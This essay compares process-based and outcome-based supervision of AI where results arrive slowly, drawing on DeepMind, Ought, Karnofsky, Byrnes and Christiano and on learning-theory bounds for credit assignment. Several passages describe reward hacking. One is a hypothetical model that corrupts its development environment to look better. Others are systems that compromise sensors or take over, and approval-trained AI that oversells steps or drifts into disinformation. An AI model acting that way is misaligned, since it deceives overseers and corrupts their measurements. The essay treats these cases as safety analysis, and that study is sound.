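# Can process-based supervision of AI compete where outcomes arrive slowly?

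## What process and outcome supervision are, and what slow feedback changes

Outcome supervision trains an AI system on the results of its work, such as whether an answer was right or a product sold. Process supervision trains it on a judge's view of whether its steps or plans look sound, formed without seeing what they lead to. In school arithmetic the result is available immediately, so a developer can use either signal. In research, company strategy and public policy, the result may take years. Feedback is slow when results take so long that few arrive during training, which leaves a developer with little data for outcome supervision.

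Process supervision has drawn interest largely as a safety measure, and people disagree about how much it reduces performance. Some of the disagreement arises because researchers have used both "process-based" and "outcome" to mean several different things, some of which overlap.

### How a model learns from a score

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developer first trains it to imitate writing by having it predict the next fragment of text across a vast body of work, adjusting the numbers after each guess until the guesses are good. The model can then write fluently about business or biology, but little in this stage favours good advice over bad. The developer therefore adds reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a person or a program gives the attempt a score (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make attempts like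 the high-scoring ones more likely.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind tested a simple version of outcome supervision in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Their model wrote 96 solutions to each of several thousand grade-school problems. The researchers threw out every solution that ended in the wrong number, trained the model to imitate the rest, and repeated the cycle. The model's only guidance was this check on the final number and five worked examples in the prompt.

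Checking a whole number against an answer key takes almost no effort, but judging a business plan may take an expert an afternoon, and training can require many thousands of scores. Developers therefore collect a limited set of judgments and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict the score a judge or checker would give. These predictions then serve as the reward for the main model, which gets better at producing whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers it scores highly by mistake.

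Reward hacking means scoring well on the training signal through behaviour the designers did not want. Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, describes a hypothetical case in which a model writes code that quietly corrupts the development environment, so that the code seems to perform better than it does. If the supervisors miss this and the score goes up, training strengthens the model's habit of finding exploits that supervisors miss. This can start with a single accident that scores well, even if the model never set out to deceive anyone.

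Models often do better on hard problems when they write out their working, which researchers call a chain of thought. A reasoning step is one unit of that working. Uesato and colleagues treat each line of a solution as a step, with the answer on the last line. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* uses the same unit to define the two methods. Outcome supervision gives feedback on the final result, and process supervision gives feedback on each step in the chain of thought.

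The two can disagree about the same piece of work. One problem in the DeepMind experiment concerns a man who changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and who goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use in two days? The model answered 12, which is right. On the way there it wrote that the man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day". A grader of answers gives this full marks and a grader of steps does not. (Even good steps are only what the model put on the page. Uesato and colleagues caution that most of the computation happens inside the network, and that the written reasoning need not represent it.)

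### Three ways to train a business advisor

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), writing for Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant, place process and outcome supervision at the two ends of a spectrum. One of their examples is an AI that advises a business on trades, product launches and hiring, which are strategic decisions that, unlike arithmetic problems, have no answer key.

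In outcome-based supervision, the developer trains a neural network on business returns or some other long-term measure, and training favours actions that look good in hindsight. An example is MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human data. One part of MuZero looks like a model of the world, but training tuned all the parts together to win games, so that part need not correspond to anything a person could interpret. A business advisor trained this way might recommend a spring product launch for reasons that nobody could recover. It would also need many finished launches to learn from, and these take a company far longer to complete than games of Go take a computer.

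In the process-based form, the advisor learns to imitate actions that look good to a human supervisor before their results are known. The supervisor has AI tools to help her examine each proposal thoroughly. Suppose she reads the case for the spring launch, checks the market estimate and the costs, and rejects the proposal. Training uses her verdict that same day. The training signal doesn't depend on whether the product would have sold, so the launch need not take place.

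The mixed form keeps the supervisor's judgment as a filter. The advisor imitates what people would choose beforehand, but where several options look about equally good to them, a predictor of long-term results picks among them. Ought calls this a "black-box predictor" on its site, meaning that nobody can inspect how it reaches its forecasts. Fitting the predictor requires data on past outcomes, but the mixed form uses those data only to choose among options that people already find acceptable. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect most real systems to fall somewhere between process and outcome supervision.

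### What "process-based" can mean

Stuhlmüller and Byun use the term to describe how a developer builds a system. The developer breaks a long task into short subtasks, each of which makes sense to a person on its own, and trains on demonstrations of those subtasks and feedback about them. Their example is a literature review on whether to take iron supplements. The system clarifies the question, searches for papers, checks whether each study is a randomised trial with participants who resemble the reader, discards the studies that fail, and summarises the rest. If no studies remain, it loosens the question and starts over. A business advisor built this way would combine market estimators, cost checkers and summarisers, each with a job that a manager could describe. Engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold in space because they understood its modules and the plan, not because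 they had watched many such telescopes unfold, and people would trust the advisor for the same reason.

Uesato and colleagues use the term more narrowly in their experiment, to mean labelling each reasoning step as right or wrong. Human annotators read a solution and marked the first line with a major mistake, which the instructions defined as incorrect information or a step that made the correct solution unreachable unless the model undid it. Lines before the mark counted as correct, and the marked line and all later ones as incorrect. The researchers used these labels to train a process-supervised reward model, which estimates after each step whether the work so far is correct. The outcome-supervised reward model also gives a score after each step, but it estimates whether the finished solution will match the answer key. A developer can therefore have step-by-step scores that derive entirely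 from results, so scoring each step does not by itself make training process-based.

The annotators had the reference solution in front of them as they labelled. This matters a good deal for slow domains, because a supervisor reading the case for a product launch, for example, has no reference solution to consult.

Karnofsky's version concerns what may influence the reward. The developer asks for a plan that looks good to humans and rewards the system based on whether the plan makes sense to them, regardless of the result when someone carries it out. The proposal is easy to misread, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) reports in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA* that it took him a 7,000-word comment thread with Karnofsky to understand it. He then explains it in detail.

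Byrnes's example is a project to make cheaper lidar, the laser sensor that some cars use to measure distance. The system thinks for a while with no internet connection and nobody to talk to, though it can have a stored copy of the internet. It then proposes a step, perhaps an email to a supplier. Usually a person or a simple script carries out the step, and the system resumes thinking. For a small fraction of proposals, the overseers pause everything and judge how reasonable the step looks, without executing it. Their judgment is the training signal, which adjusts only the thinking since the previous step. The supplier may reply, and the project may succeed or collapse, but none of that affects the reward. Byrnes notes that the idea is now also called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The approval is foresight approval, a judge's estimate of how useful an action will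 be, made before seeing its consequences.

A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose the advisor brainstorms for five hours in a way no human can follow and then proposes a single email. Byrnes points out that this still counts as process-based in Karnofsky's sense, provided the system had no contact with the outside world during those hours. It would hardly count for Stuhlmüller and Byun, whose version, as Byrnes reads it, depends on limiting the opaque computation between visible steps. Or suppose a grader labels every line of the advisor's reasoning by looking up how similar decisions turned out. The labels would be fine-grained but would still depend on outcomes. Uesato and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that a person who evaluates steps may be judging the steps themselves or deferring to evaluations of the outcomes they led to.

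Byrnes also presses a more basic objection, that calling any of this "process-based" is almost a shell game. A printed step looks like part of a process when one reads the printouts in order. Set beside the hidden thinking that produced it, the same printout is an outcome. I take the objection to be right about the word and less damaging to the method, since

 what counts where results are slow is the moment at which the judge gives a verdict, and under each of these versions that moment can come before any result is in.

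### What counts as an outcome

The meaning of "outcome" also varies. In the DeepMind experiment, it is a whole-number answer that a program checks against a key. Some industrial measures are nearly as easy to check. Uesato and colleagues cite computer chip layout, where a developer can train on power consumption and chip area, while judging each step would require detailed expert knowledge of chip design.

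Elsewhere, "outcome" means a judge's opinion of the finished work. The outcome-based search engine that Stuhlmüller and Byun describe learns from users' ratings of the documents it retrieves. Those ratings arrive within minutes, but they record whether the documents seemed useful. A reader who acts on a bad document may not discover that it was bad until much later, if ever.

An outcome can also be what happens in the world, possibly years later, such as whether the launch made money, the hire worked out, or the vaccine policy had the predicted long-term effects. This is what most people care about when they ask whether advice was good. Ought says gathering data on such outcomes is "somewhere between expensive and impossible" for tasks such as long-range forecasting, policy, institutional planning and AI safety research, and contrasts predicting 30-minute consequences with predicting 30-year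 ones.

The business advisor can get all of these kinds of feedback on a single proposal. A program can check the arithmetic, the board can rate the proposal the same day, and in five years the board can learn from the accounts how the launch went. The advisor's short-term trades may settle within a day, while a senior hire may take years to judge, so the speed of feedback depends more on the decision than on the industry.

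In slow domains, training tends to use the board's rating in place of the accounts, because the rating is available in time. Stuhlmüller and Byun worry about this gap between measures that show "things seem good" and the fact that "things are good". Uesato and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant trained on total user satisfaction, which may steer users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy and so raise reported satisfaction. If the assistant is instead trained on people's evaluations of each action, it may still happen to change what users want, but training does not reward the change.

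The substitution also confuses the comparison between methods. Suppose a panel scores a complete five-year strategy before anyone has acted on it. This is outcome supervision by analogy with the search engine, since the panel rates the finished product, but it is process-based by Karnofsky's definition, since the panel rewards a plan for looking good. An experiment in which "outcome-based" training wins on strategy documents may therefore have compared two kinds of opinion, and have no bearing on training that uses actual results. A score given before the judge has seen what the plan leads to is a judgment in foresight, however finished the document is.

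Uesato and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that outcome feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback suits the rest. Slow feedback moves tasks from the first group to the second, even though the definition of success stays the same. For example, profit after five years may be an excellent measure of a launch, but it is of little use to a developer who has to finish training this spring.

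### Being worse and being seen to be worse

Competitiveness cost, also called the alignment tax in AI safety, is the performance a developer gives up by using a safer training method. In Byrnes's comparison, Team A's chief executive insists on process-based supervision, while Team B's lets the engineers do whatever makes the most powerful AI. The competitiveness cost is how much more powerful Team B's system turns out to be. It can be zero, or negative if the safer method works better. Byrnes expects it to be very high for future systems, while Stuhlmüller and Byun expect process supervision to help with long tasks where outcomes are missing.

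The comparison assumes that somebody can tell which system is more powerful, which may not be true when feedback is slow. In an invented example, products that Team B's advisor recommends succeed 55 per cent of the time, and products that Team A's recommends succeed 50 per cent of the time. Each advises a company that launches two products a year. After five years and ten launches each, Team A's advisor has about an even chance of having matched or beaten the other's record. Team A's client loses money by using the worse advisor, but has almost no way of seeing this from its own results. Economists use the term "credence good" for something whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it.

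An advisor can also look worse than its rival when its advice is just as good. It may lose the contract because its memos are plainer or admit more doubt, in which case the developer loses sales but the client's advice is no worse. A developer deciding whether it can afford process supervision will first feel the effects of how good the advice looks, while any difference in its actual quality affects the people who live with the decisions.

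Buyers who cannot wait for results have to choose advice by how good it looks, and a judge's opinion of finished work measures much the same thing. A developer who trains an AI on such opinions is therefore training it to give advice that buyers will choose. Whether the advice also gets better depends on how closely scores given beforehand track later results. Researchers call this predictive validity and usually state it as a correlation.

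## The argument for process supervision, and the argument that it costs too much

In Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that process supervision is safer than training on results, and they also expect it to work better on tasks whose results take years. Byrnes accepts part of the safety argument but doubts that an AI trained with Karnofsky's version of the method could get anything significant done.

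### The case for supervising process

People trust many conclusions, as they trusted the Webb telescope, because of the reasoning behind them. Archaeologists have no record of when the first stone tools were made, so they infer the age from the layer of sediment around the tools and the magnetic traces in its minerals. Stuhlmüller and Byun want people to be able to trust AI on long-range questions for a similar reason.

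They worry partly about the order in which AI acquires skills. Developers can quickly collect data on keeping people engaged with videos, persuading them in short conversations and designing new toxic molecules, but not on long-range forecasting or policy. Developers who rely on results alone will therefore get capable persuaders well before capable policy analysts. If someone can reliably break long tasks into short ones, training data become available for every part, and AI can help people plan as much as it helps them persuade.

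The safety argument is that nobody can write down an objective such as "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", so developers train on a measurable stand-in, and a more capable system finds more ways to raise that measure. If compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution is easier than doing the job, Stuhlmüller and Byun expect that some system will eventually do it, and they think this could end in AI systems taking over. If developers never train on a measure of results, the system has no such measure to game.

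However, the AI can still game the judge's approval. Byrnes points out that training on approval favours steps that look better than they are. He expects the AI's explanations to grow more elaborate, and to gradually turn into disinformation wherever the auditor cannot check them. Karnofsky replies that overselling a step to an auditor is not the sort of habit that leads to an AI escaping human control, and Byrnes is inclined to agree. That may be good enough for safety, but an oversold plan is still a serious failure for a client who is paying for a five-year strategy.

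### Which method would become entrenched

Stuhlmüller and Byun describe process-based and outcome-based supervision as possible "attractors", states that systems tend to fall into and stay in. Suppose an engineer adjusts all the modules of a process-based business advisor together to raise one overall metric, such as returns. The metric improves, but the market estimator, like the parts of MuZero, no longer has to do anything a person could interpret. Restoring its old role would mean accepting a lower score on that metric. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that, in some sense, a developer can almost always do better on any one metric by training the whole system end to end like this.

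A process-based system might also keep itself process-based. One component would suggest changes, with reasons, and another would review them. The reviewer would reject any change justified only by an improvement in some overall metric, because it would leave a component without a role that made sense on its own. Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that this is the weaker of the two protections. It works for one system at a time, and it assumes a fairly sharp distinction between components that have a clear role and those that don't.

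In a comment on the forum version of *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Ivan Vendrov asked why the people who maintain a system would install such a reviewer, since they would face "strong pressure to optimize end-to-end for the outcome metric". He thought process-based systems had a better chance of winning on price, because a company that builds a robotic arm can join a general-purpose vision network to a general-purpose action network and share the cost of training both with many other products. In a second comment, Vendrov also questioned the safety argument. If he knows which outcome a developer optimised a system for, he can probably predict its failures better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. People might therefore do better to use their limited supervision to specify the outcome.

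The history of machine learning supports Vendrov, as Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledge. Computer vision and language processing both started with structured systems, which end-to-end training replaced. The structured systems are now much worse on standard benchmarks, and in 2022 nobody knew how to make them competitive. Stuhlmüller and Byun add that DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for training on outcomes, and a research taste that favoured outcome-based systems "even in cases where they work worse".

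Vision and language benchmarks return results immediately, though. A maintainer who wants better five-year returns has to optimise for something that arrives sooner, such as the board's ratings or renewed contracts, and specifying the real outcome more carefully does not make it arrive sooner. Stuhlmüller and Byun also don't need process supervision to win everywhere. They think the world is "likely in good shape" if, by the time AI transforms the economy, most systems are largely process-based, with small amounts of optimisation for outcomes. If early advanced systems cause trouble, they expect people to switch to process-based systems for the most important uses, provided that someone has already learned how to build them.

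### Approval in place of goals

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom Stuhlmüller and Byun thank for discussions, had already proposed the underlying idea in 2014 as "approval-directed agents", an alternative to machines that pursue goals. He imagined a human called Hugh and an AI called Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. A follow-up on the explanatory site Arbital, *Abstract approval-direction*, defines V(*a*) as the extent to which the operator would on reflection consider *a* a good action, and Arthur picks the action that maximises V. In a goal-directed design, the developer would instead write down a utility function U and build an agent that tries to maximise U.

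Christiano acknowledged that Arthur, the AI, is limited by the ability of the weaker party, because he acts only on what looks good to both him and Hugh, the human judge. In chess, for example, Arthur would make the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. But mistakes in the design do less harm. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur works carelessly too and Hugh soon notices, whereas an AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to conceal the error. Christiano hoped to raise the limit over time by starting with a simple AI and an ordinary human judge and then strengthening both, with AI assistants helping the judge at each stage.

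Karnofsky, drawing on conversations with Christiano and the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Carl Shulman, imagined how a company might use process-based training. The company, Magma, expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year and wants to do so safely. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* counts AIs trained this way among the "limited" systems, which are less useful than the company's best but also less dangerous. Such an AI can earn reward it does not deserve only by misleading a person who reads a plan. Karnofsky considers this review a relatively simple process compared with everything an AI might tamper with if its reward depended on events in the world.

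He also describes an AI that has to prototype a solar panel more than twice as cost-efficient as the best available. It could hand over software that nobody can read and step-by-step orders for factory workers, and point out that its past instructions worked. Or it could explain the engineering so well that a team of people could build the panel themselves. A manufacturer might reasonably settle for the orders, since it can test the panel and start building a record of the AI's successes. An AI advising on twenty-year policy has no such record, so its clients have to rely on its explanation.

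### Why the cost could be high

Byrnes thinks people underestimate how strange an AI trained on approval would be. He compares it to an employee who believes, before sending each email, that the world will end when she presses Send, and that her boss will then judge whether sending it would have been right. The world doesn't end, but she believes the same thing about the next email. Real employees, even lazy or corrupt ones, know that the recipient might reply and that they will see their boss next week. The AI considers consequences only because its judge might foresee them and have an opinion about them.

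Process supervision is difficult partly because the auditor lacks the project's context. Suppose the AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes to email the bolt supplier to ask what tempering temperature its factory uses for steel. This might be an excellent step, but the auditor can't know that without a deep understanding of metallurgy and the design so far. Because the AI has no stake in the project, she has to judge whether this email, out of a thousand or a million similarly reasonable proposals, is the one that moves the work forward. Byrnes expects the project to go much worse than if the auditor ran it herself, unless each audit repeats a large part of the work.

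The AI also has trouble acting to gain information. In Byrnes's lidar project, the AI says it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit for laser pulses and asks to buy the relevant safety standard for $225. It may already know the answer. The auditor can ask herself whether she would be unsure in its place, but the AI has read different things and spent longer on the project. Training therefore favours purchases that look informative to her, whether or not they teach the AI anything it needs.

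Finally, an AI under process supervision cannot act for reasons that people don't understand. Byrnes's example is move 37, played by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Expert commentators said their teachers would have slapped their wrists for playing the way AlphaGo did. Someone grading move 37 by ordinary standards, before the outcome was known, would have marked it down, and training would have discouraged it. Christiano has described the same dilemma with an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an inscrutable argument about physics. People can approve the design and see whether it works, or they can refuse it, but if they always refuse such proposals, they permanently rule out part of what the AI could do.

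Byrnes calls the cost for future systems very big and "potentially infinite". He allowed in 2023 that it might be zero or negative for the AI of that time, which wasn't very good at figuring things out or learning from its mistakes. That concession applies less as AI improves at both. His estimate assumes that future AI will learn roughly as a brain does over a lifetime, by acting and planning with a model of the world, and he warns that the estimate might not apply to language models.

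In all of these examples, feedback arrives quickly. A supplier can reply within days, the standard can be downloaded, and a game of Go ends within hours. AlphaGo could learn the value of unusual moves by playing a vast number of games against itself.

### The argument that slow feedback shrinks the cost

Byrnes's Team B may use any training method it likes, including judgments given beforehand. The competitiveness cost to Team A, which has to use process supervision, is therefore

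performance with judgments and results − performance with judgments alone.

The argument that this difference shrinks when feedback is slow has four premises.

1. A developer free to use any method can train on judgments too, so a developer who uses only process supervision gives up no more than what results would add.
2. Results improve an AI's decisions of a certain kind only if they come from decisions of that kind.
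3. Where feedback is slow, few such results are available before training ends.
4. A few results add little to what judgments already teach.

Process supervision therefore puts an AI at little disadvantage where feedback is slow. The AI would still have the handicaps that Byrnes describes, but Team B's AI would have most of them too. If the judges are poor, both AIs may give poor advice, but the conclusion concerns only the gap between them. Process supervision could even be an advantage if Team B trained on results out of habit where judgments worked better. The research taste that Stuhlmüller and Byun describe makes that possible.

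The terms of the comparison imply that Team B can train on judgments, whatever the facts about archives, transfer or unusual strategies. Those facts do affect how much results add, so they matter for the other three premises.

#### Old cases and early results

Results can be plentiful even when each one takes years to arrive. Suppose the firms in an industry launch 500 products a year, and each takes five years to succeed or fail. After the first five years, 500 results come in every year. Company accounts and evaluations of past policies record many results of decisions people have already made. A developer can train a model on these records to predict results, then use its predictions to reward an AI, even when few results are available for the AI's own decisions. Christiano remarked in 2014 that there are far more data showing that one thing leads to another than data showing that a user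 approves of something.

An AI learns less from old cases than from fresh ones, however. A company's accounts show how its launches went, but contain no results for the launches it dropped. If the AI proposes something new, the accounts may contain nothing comparable. Markets also change, and a language model may already have read how a famous case ended, so its prediction would come partly from memory.

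Team A can also make some use of the archive. It can choose judges who did well on old cases, or let judges study those cases, and then have them score new proposals before any results are in, so the training signal is still a judgment made in foresight. If Team A instead scored every proposal with a predictor fitted to past returns, it would be training on outcomes again, though Ought's mixed form would let it use the predictor to break ties. Team B's advantage from old cases is whatever such a predictor can find in them that well-prepared judges miss. The size of that advantage depends on how many cases there are and how much luck affects each one.

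Slow projects also produce early results. It may take five years to learn whether a product launch succeeded, but the supplier replies this week, the prototype passes or fails its test next month, and the first orders come in long before the profits. Team B can let its judges read the supplier's reply before they score the email. Karnofsky's version of process supervision forbids this, however quickly the reply arrives. Byrnes's worries about context and information therefore apply inside a slow project too. The claim that few results are available is weakest here, and Team A will be at the greatest disadvantage where early results are a good guide to the final one. Team B will have far fewer early results to use for a vaccine policy whose effects appear only after decades.

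#### Skill learned on fast tasks

Team B can train its AI on tasks with fast results, such as programs that either run or fail, games and week-long sales campaigns, and hope that habits like checking assumptions and revising a failing plan carry over to five-year strategic decisions. Some knowledge clearly does carry over between time scales, since language models learn a fair amount about how events unfold over years by predicting the next piece of text. If skill learned from fast results also carries over, Team B's AI will improve at slow work without training on any slow results, and the premise that results help only with decisions of their own kind is false.

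Team A could follow the same plan, training on results for programming and on judgments for strategy. That would remove most of Team B's advantage from transfer, but Team A would then take on the risk it had hoped to avoid. An AI that has learned to cheat on software tests might carry that habit into its strategy memos, along with its better planning. Stuhlmüller and Byun would tolerate small amounts of outcome optimisation. Karnofsky describes systems that the developer rewards "rarely or never" for their results.

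How much Team A loses by using process supervision therefore depends on why it wants it. If it wants sound strategic advice and doesn't object to outcome training on other tasks, transfer helps both teams about equally. If it wants an AI that has never learned to pursue results, it gives up everything that would carry over from outcome training on fast tasks, however slow the feedback is in the domain where it sells advice. We would need experiments to find out how much carries over.

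#### One strategy worth more than the rest

Even a few results could add a great deal if one of them revealed an exceptional strategy. In an invented example, an AI makes 100 proposals. Ninety-nine are conventional and would each earn £1 million. The other is odd, a business equivalent of AlphaGo's move 37, and would earn £200 million. A judge who approves every conventional proposal and rejects the odd one is right 99 times out of 100, but she gives up £200 million of a possible £299 million, about two-thirds of the total.

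But most odd proposals fail. Suppose that for each one that earns £200 million, 99 others lose £3 million each. Backing all 100 loses £97 million, so a judge who rejects them all does better than a rival who accepts them all. Team B gains only if its AI can pick out the winner beforehand. To learn that from results, the AI needs many results from odd proposals, which are even rarer than results from conventional ones. AlphaGo could risk a move that looked wrong because it had played so many games and could search ahead from the position on the board. Without a comparable simulator, a large archive of odd bets or some insight carried over from faster work, Team B's AI can't pick the winner any better than the judge can.

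How the judge scores actions also matters. In an example from Christiano, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh, the judge, knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, Arthur expects a score of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for staying put, so he drives across. These scores don't reflect how much worse a collapse is than a delay. Hugh can correct this by giving a far lower score to crossing a bridge that collapses than to waiting at one that holds.

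The same correction works for large gains. A judge who only marks proposals as sensible or not will block nearly every long shot, but she will let some through if she instead multiplies the size of the gain by its chance of success. She would approve the £200 million proposal, for example, if she thought it had at least a 2 per cent chance and a failure would cost £3 million. But she has to understand the case for a proposal well enough to estimate that chance, and she could not do so for a move like AlphaGo's.

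## How many outcomes a learner needs

The argument that slow feedback puts process supervision at less of a disadvantage assumes that few outcomes arrive before training ends and that a few outcomes add little. Whether 50 finished product launches count as few depends on how much a learner can learn from each one. If a launch fails after twenty decisions, the learner sees a single failure and has to work out which of the twenty caused it, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. A judge who scores each decision separately provides twenty scores for the same launch.

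Theorists have calculated how much more data a learner needs when it gets only final outcomes, without a score for each step. Depending on the assumptions, it needs either a modest multiple of the data or more than any industry could supply.

### When the total is enough

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) considers a learner that has only an archive of finished projects. Each record lists the situation (the state) and the action taken at every step, along with the total reward at the end. The total is the sum of the rewards for each step, which the archive doesn't contain.

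The learner starts with a list of candidate reward models, each assigning a reward to every action in every state. It picks the model whose predicted totals best fit the recorded totals by least squares, and uses it to fill in the missing step rewards. It can then use any method designed for step-by-step data.

Their Theorem 1 limits how wrong the chosen model can be about a new policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions that may differ from the one behind the archive. Let J(π) be the average total reward that policy π really earns, and Ĵ(π) the average that the model predicts. The archive holds n independent projects of H steps each, and the true reward model is one of M candidates. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π satisfies

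|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ constant × √( H³ × C(π) × log(M/δ) / n ).

If projects become twice as long, the learner needs eight times as many of them to keep the bound the same. Halving the error takes four times as many projects.

C(π) measures coverage. Each state and action has a ratio: how often the new policy reaches that state and takes that action, divided by how often the pair appears in the archive. C(π) is the largest of these ratios. If managers in a certain position chose a spring launch one time in five, and the new advisor always chooses it there, the ratio is 5. If no manager ever chose it, the ratio is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing, even if the untried proposal is brilliant.

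An older analysis applied the same ratio to whole projects, which is far more demanding. Suppose past managers made 20 yes-or-no decisions in each project by tossing coins. Any single choice appears in half the records, so C(π) is 2 for a policy that follows one fixed sequence. The complete sequence appears on average once in every 1,048,576 projects. Jia and colleagues prove that covering single steps is enough, so the number of projects needed grows only polynomially (as a power of H) rather than doubling with every extra step.

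This is surprising, because a model could overrate the choice of supplier, underrate the advertising by the same amount, and still get the total right. But in a well-covered archive, many projects reach the same halfway state by different routes, and what happens next doesn't depend on the route. If the model's error over the first half varied by route, its error over the second half could not cancel this on every route, and some totals would be wrong. A model that fits the totals must therefore make nearly the same error on every route into a common state, and errors that consistent also cancel under the new policy. The errors can vary more in states that the archive rarely reaches, but the new policy reaches those at most C(π) times as often as the archive does.

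A polynomial number of outcomes can still be large. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, give a more exact count for outcomes that are sums of step rewards. To get within ε of the best policy, a learner that sees only totals needs on the order of H⁴/ε² projects, where H is the number of steps. The known lower bound for a learner that sees step rewards is of order H³/ε², so learning from totals adds a factor of H. Their hard case has two actions, no uncertainty about what follows each action, and coverage of at most 2, so the extra factor comes only from combining H rewards into one number. For 20-step projects, the factor is about 20. A developer can easily collect that much extra data in a computer game, but a company that gets ten results a year would need a century instead of five years.

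### How the trace of an early step fades

Manufacturers also face a credit assignment problem when a finished product fails its final test. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) applies one model to both factories and AI reasoning, and finds that the evidence a step leaves in the final result decays exponentially with the number of steps that follow.

The model compares two hypotheses about step t, for instance that it was sound or that it was flawed. Right after the step, the project is more likely to be in good condition under one hypothesis than under the other. Emadi measures the difference with a statistic called the chi-squared divergence, written Δ², which is the signal. Every later stage blurs it, because good projects go wrong and bad ones recover. The contraction η is the largest share of the difference that can survive one stage. At the end of an H-stage project, the difference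 between the final results is at most

η^(H−t) × Δ².

A learner that sees only final results needs roughly one divided by this quantity, at the least, to tell the hypotheses apart. Turned round, the bound gives a critical horizon, the furthest distance from the end at which n results can reliably reveal anything about a step:

critical horizon ≈ ln(n × Δ²) / ln(1/η).

Emadi's example is a semiconductor process with 50 stages, a contraction of 0.85, a signal of 0.2 and 10,000 test wafers. Dividing ln(2,000), or 7.60, by 0.1625 gives about 47 stages. Final tests alone can't reach the earliest of the 50 stages, so the factory needs at least one inspection along the way.

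For a company with only 50 finished projects, the numerator falls to ln(10), or 2.30, and the horizon falls to about 14 steps. In a 20-step project, the company could learn nothing reliable about the first five steps from results alone.

In an invented example, a project is always either on track or in trouble, with about a 4 per cent chance of switching at each stage. Its contraction is 0.85. A sound step that raises the chance of being on track from 50 to 72 per cent has a signal of 0.2. Fourteen stages later, the success rate is 57 per cent instead of 50. That difference of seven percentage points is also the standard error of a success rate measured over 50 projects. At the horizon, therefore, the effect is no bigger than the noise, and a careful analyst would want a wider margin. In Emadi's simulations with 1,000 results, accuracy at attributing results to a step fell to chance at or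 before the predicted horizon.

The horizon depends heavily on the contraction. With 50 results and the same signal, it is 6 steps at a contraction of 0.7 and 45 steps at 0.95. The amount of data matters much less, because the formula takes the logarithm of the number of results. At a contraction of 0.85, ten times as many results would add only 14 steps. Going from 10,000 results to 50 removes 99.5 per cent of the data but shortens the horizon by about two-thirds.

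The decay also limits how much a forgotten step matters. In the invented project, taking the sound step raises the success rate forty stages later by less than one percentage point, so an AI that never learns to take it loses little. But a long project has many such steps, and together they could matter a good deal. A mistake that no later work can repair has a more lasting effect on the success rate, unless most projects fail for other reasons anyway.

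Developers can sometimes get more outcomes from a project by replaying it from the middle. They run it to the end many times after each possible action and use the results to score the action. Jia and colleagues prove that this works if the score is the action's advantage, meaning how much better it does than the policy's average from the same state. Using the expected final result as the score can teach the wrong policy. Replays also have diminishing returns because they share a starting point. Emadi calculates that if their results have a correlation of 0.2, 500 replays are worth only about five independent ones. Developers can replay work on a proof or a computer program, but not five years of running a company.

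### Why the two results differ

Emadi attributes the disagreement to coverage. In long processes where any step may fail, C(π) grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the guarantee from Jia and colleagues becomes useless. Coverage explains part of the disagreement, but even good coverage would not always be enough for the learner to succeed.

A lock with 20 switches might open only if all 20 are in the right position. In an archive of attempts by people who set the switches at random, each position of each switch appears in about half the records, so coverage is excellent. But only about one attempt in a million opens the lock, and the rest fail in the same way, however many switches were right. Ren and Xie prove that outcomes of this kind can require on the order of 2^H records even when C(π) is at most 2. For 20 steps, their bound implies that a learner needs more than 262,144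 records to reliably come within 12.5 percentage points of the best success rate. If the lock instead paid £1 for every correct switch, a few dozen totals would be enough to work out the combination.

The number of outcomes a learner needs therefore depends mainly on how steps are assumed to combine. Jia and colleagues assume that the outcome is a sum to which each step contributes separately. Emadi studies tasks where one wrong step makes the whole task fail. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time, a 100-step process gets 99 steps right on average but succeeds completely only 37 per cent of the time.

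Slow projects come in both kinds. A retail chain's earnings are the sum of its branches' earnings, so a developer could learn a fair amount about choosing sites from the totals. A new drug has to pass the laboratory, the trials and the regulator, and a failure at any stage leaves the company with nothing to sell. Many strategies fall between these two cases. Ren and Xie show that polynomial amounts of data are still enough for some of them, provided the outcome retains enough information about the separate steps.

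Coverage is a separate problem for language models. The proof by Jia and colleagues relies on different projects passing through the same state. In a language model, the state is usually the whole text so far, and two long strategy memos almost never share a state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in that case, coverage of steps amounts to coverage of entire texts. A developer could group texts by meaning, as Emadi does by treating "Therefore x = 5" and "Thus we conclude x equals 5" as the same state. States would then recur, but this helps only if the grouping preserves the differences that affect the result.

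A learner that runs its own new projects can at least choose which ones to try. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that in this case, too, a learner with only totals can need just about H times as many attempts as one with step rewards, if some fixed mix of experience would cover every policy the learner might adopt. Without that condition, even a two-step project can be hard. In a two-step problem the paper constructs, where rewards depend on d features, a learner with step rewards needs about d²/ε² attempts, while a learner with only totals needs a number that grows exponentially with d.

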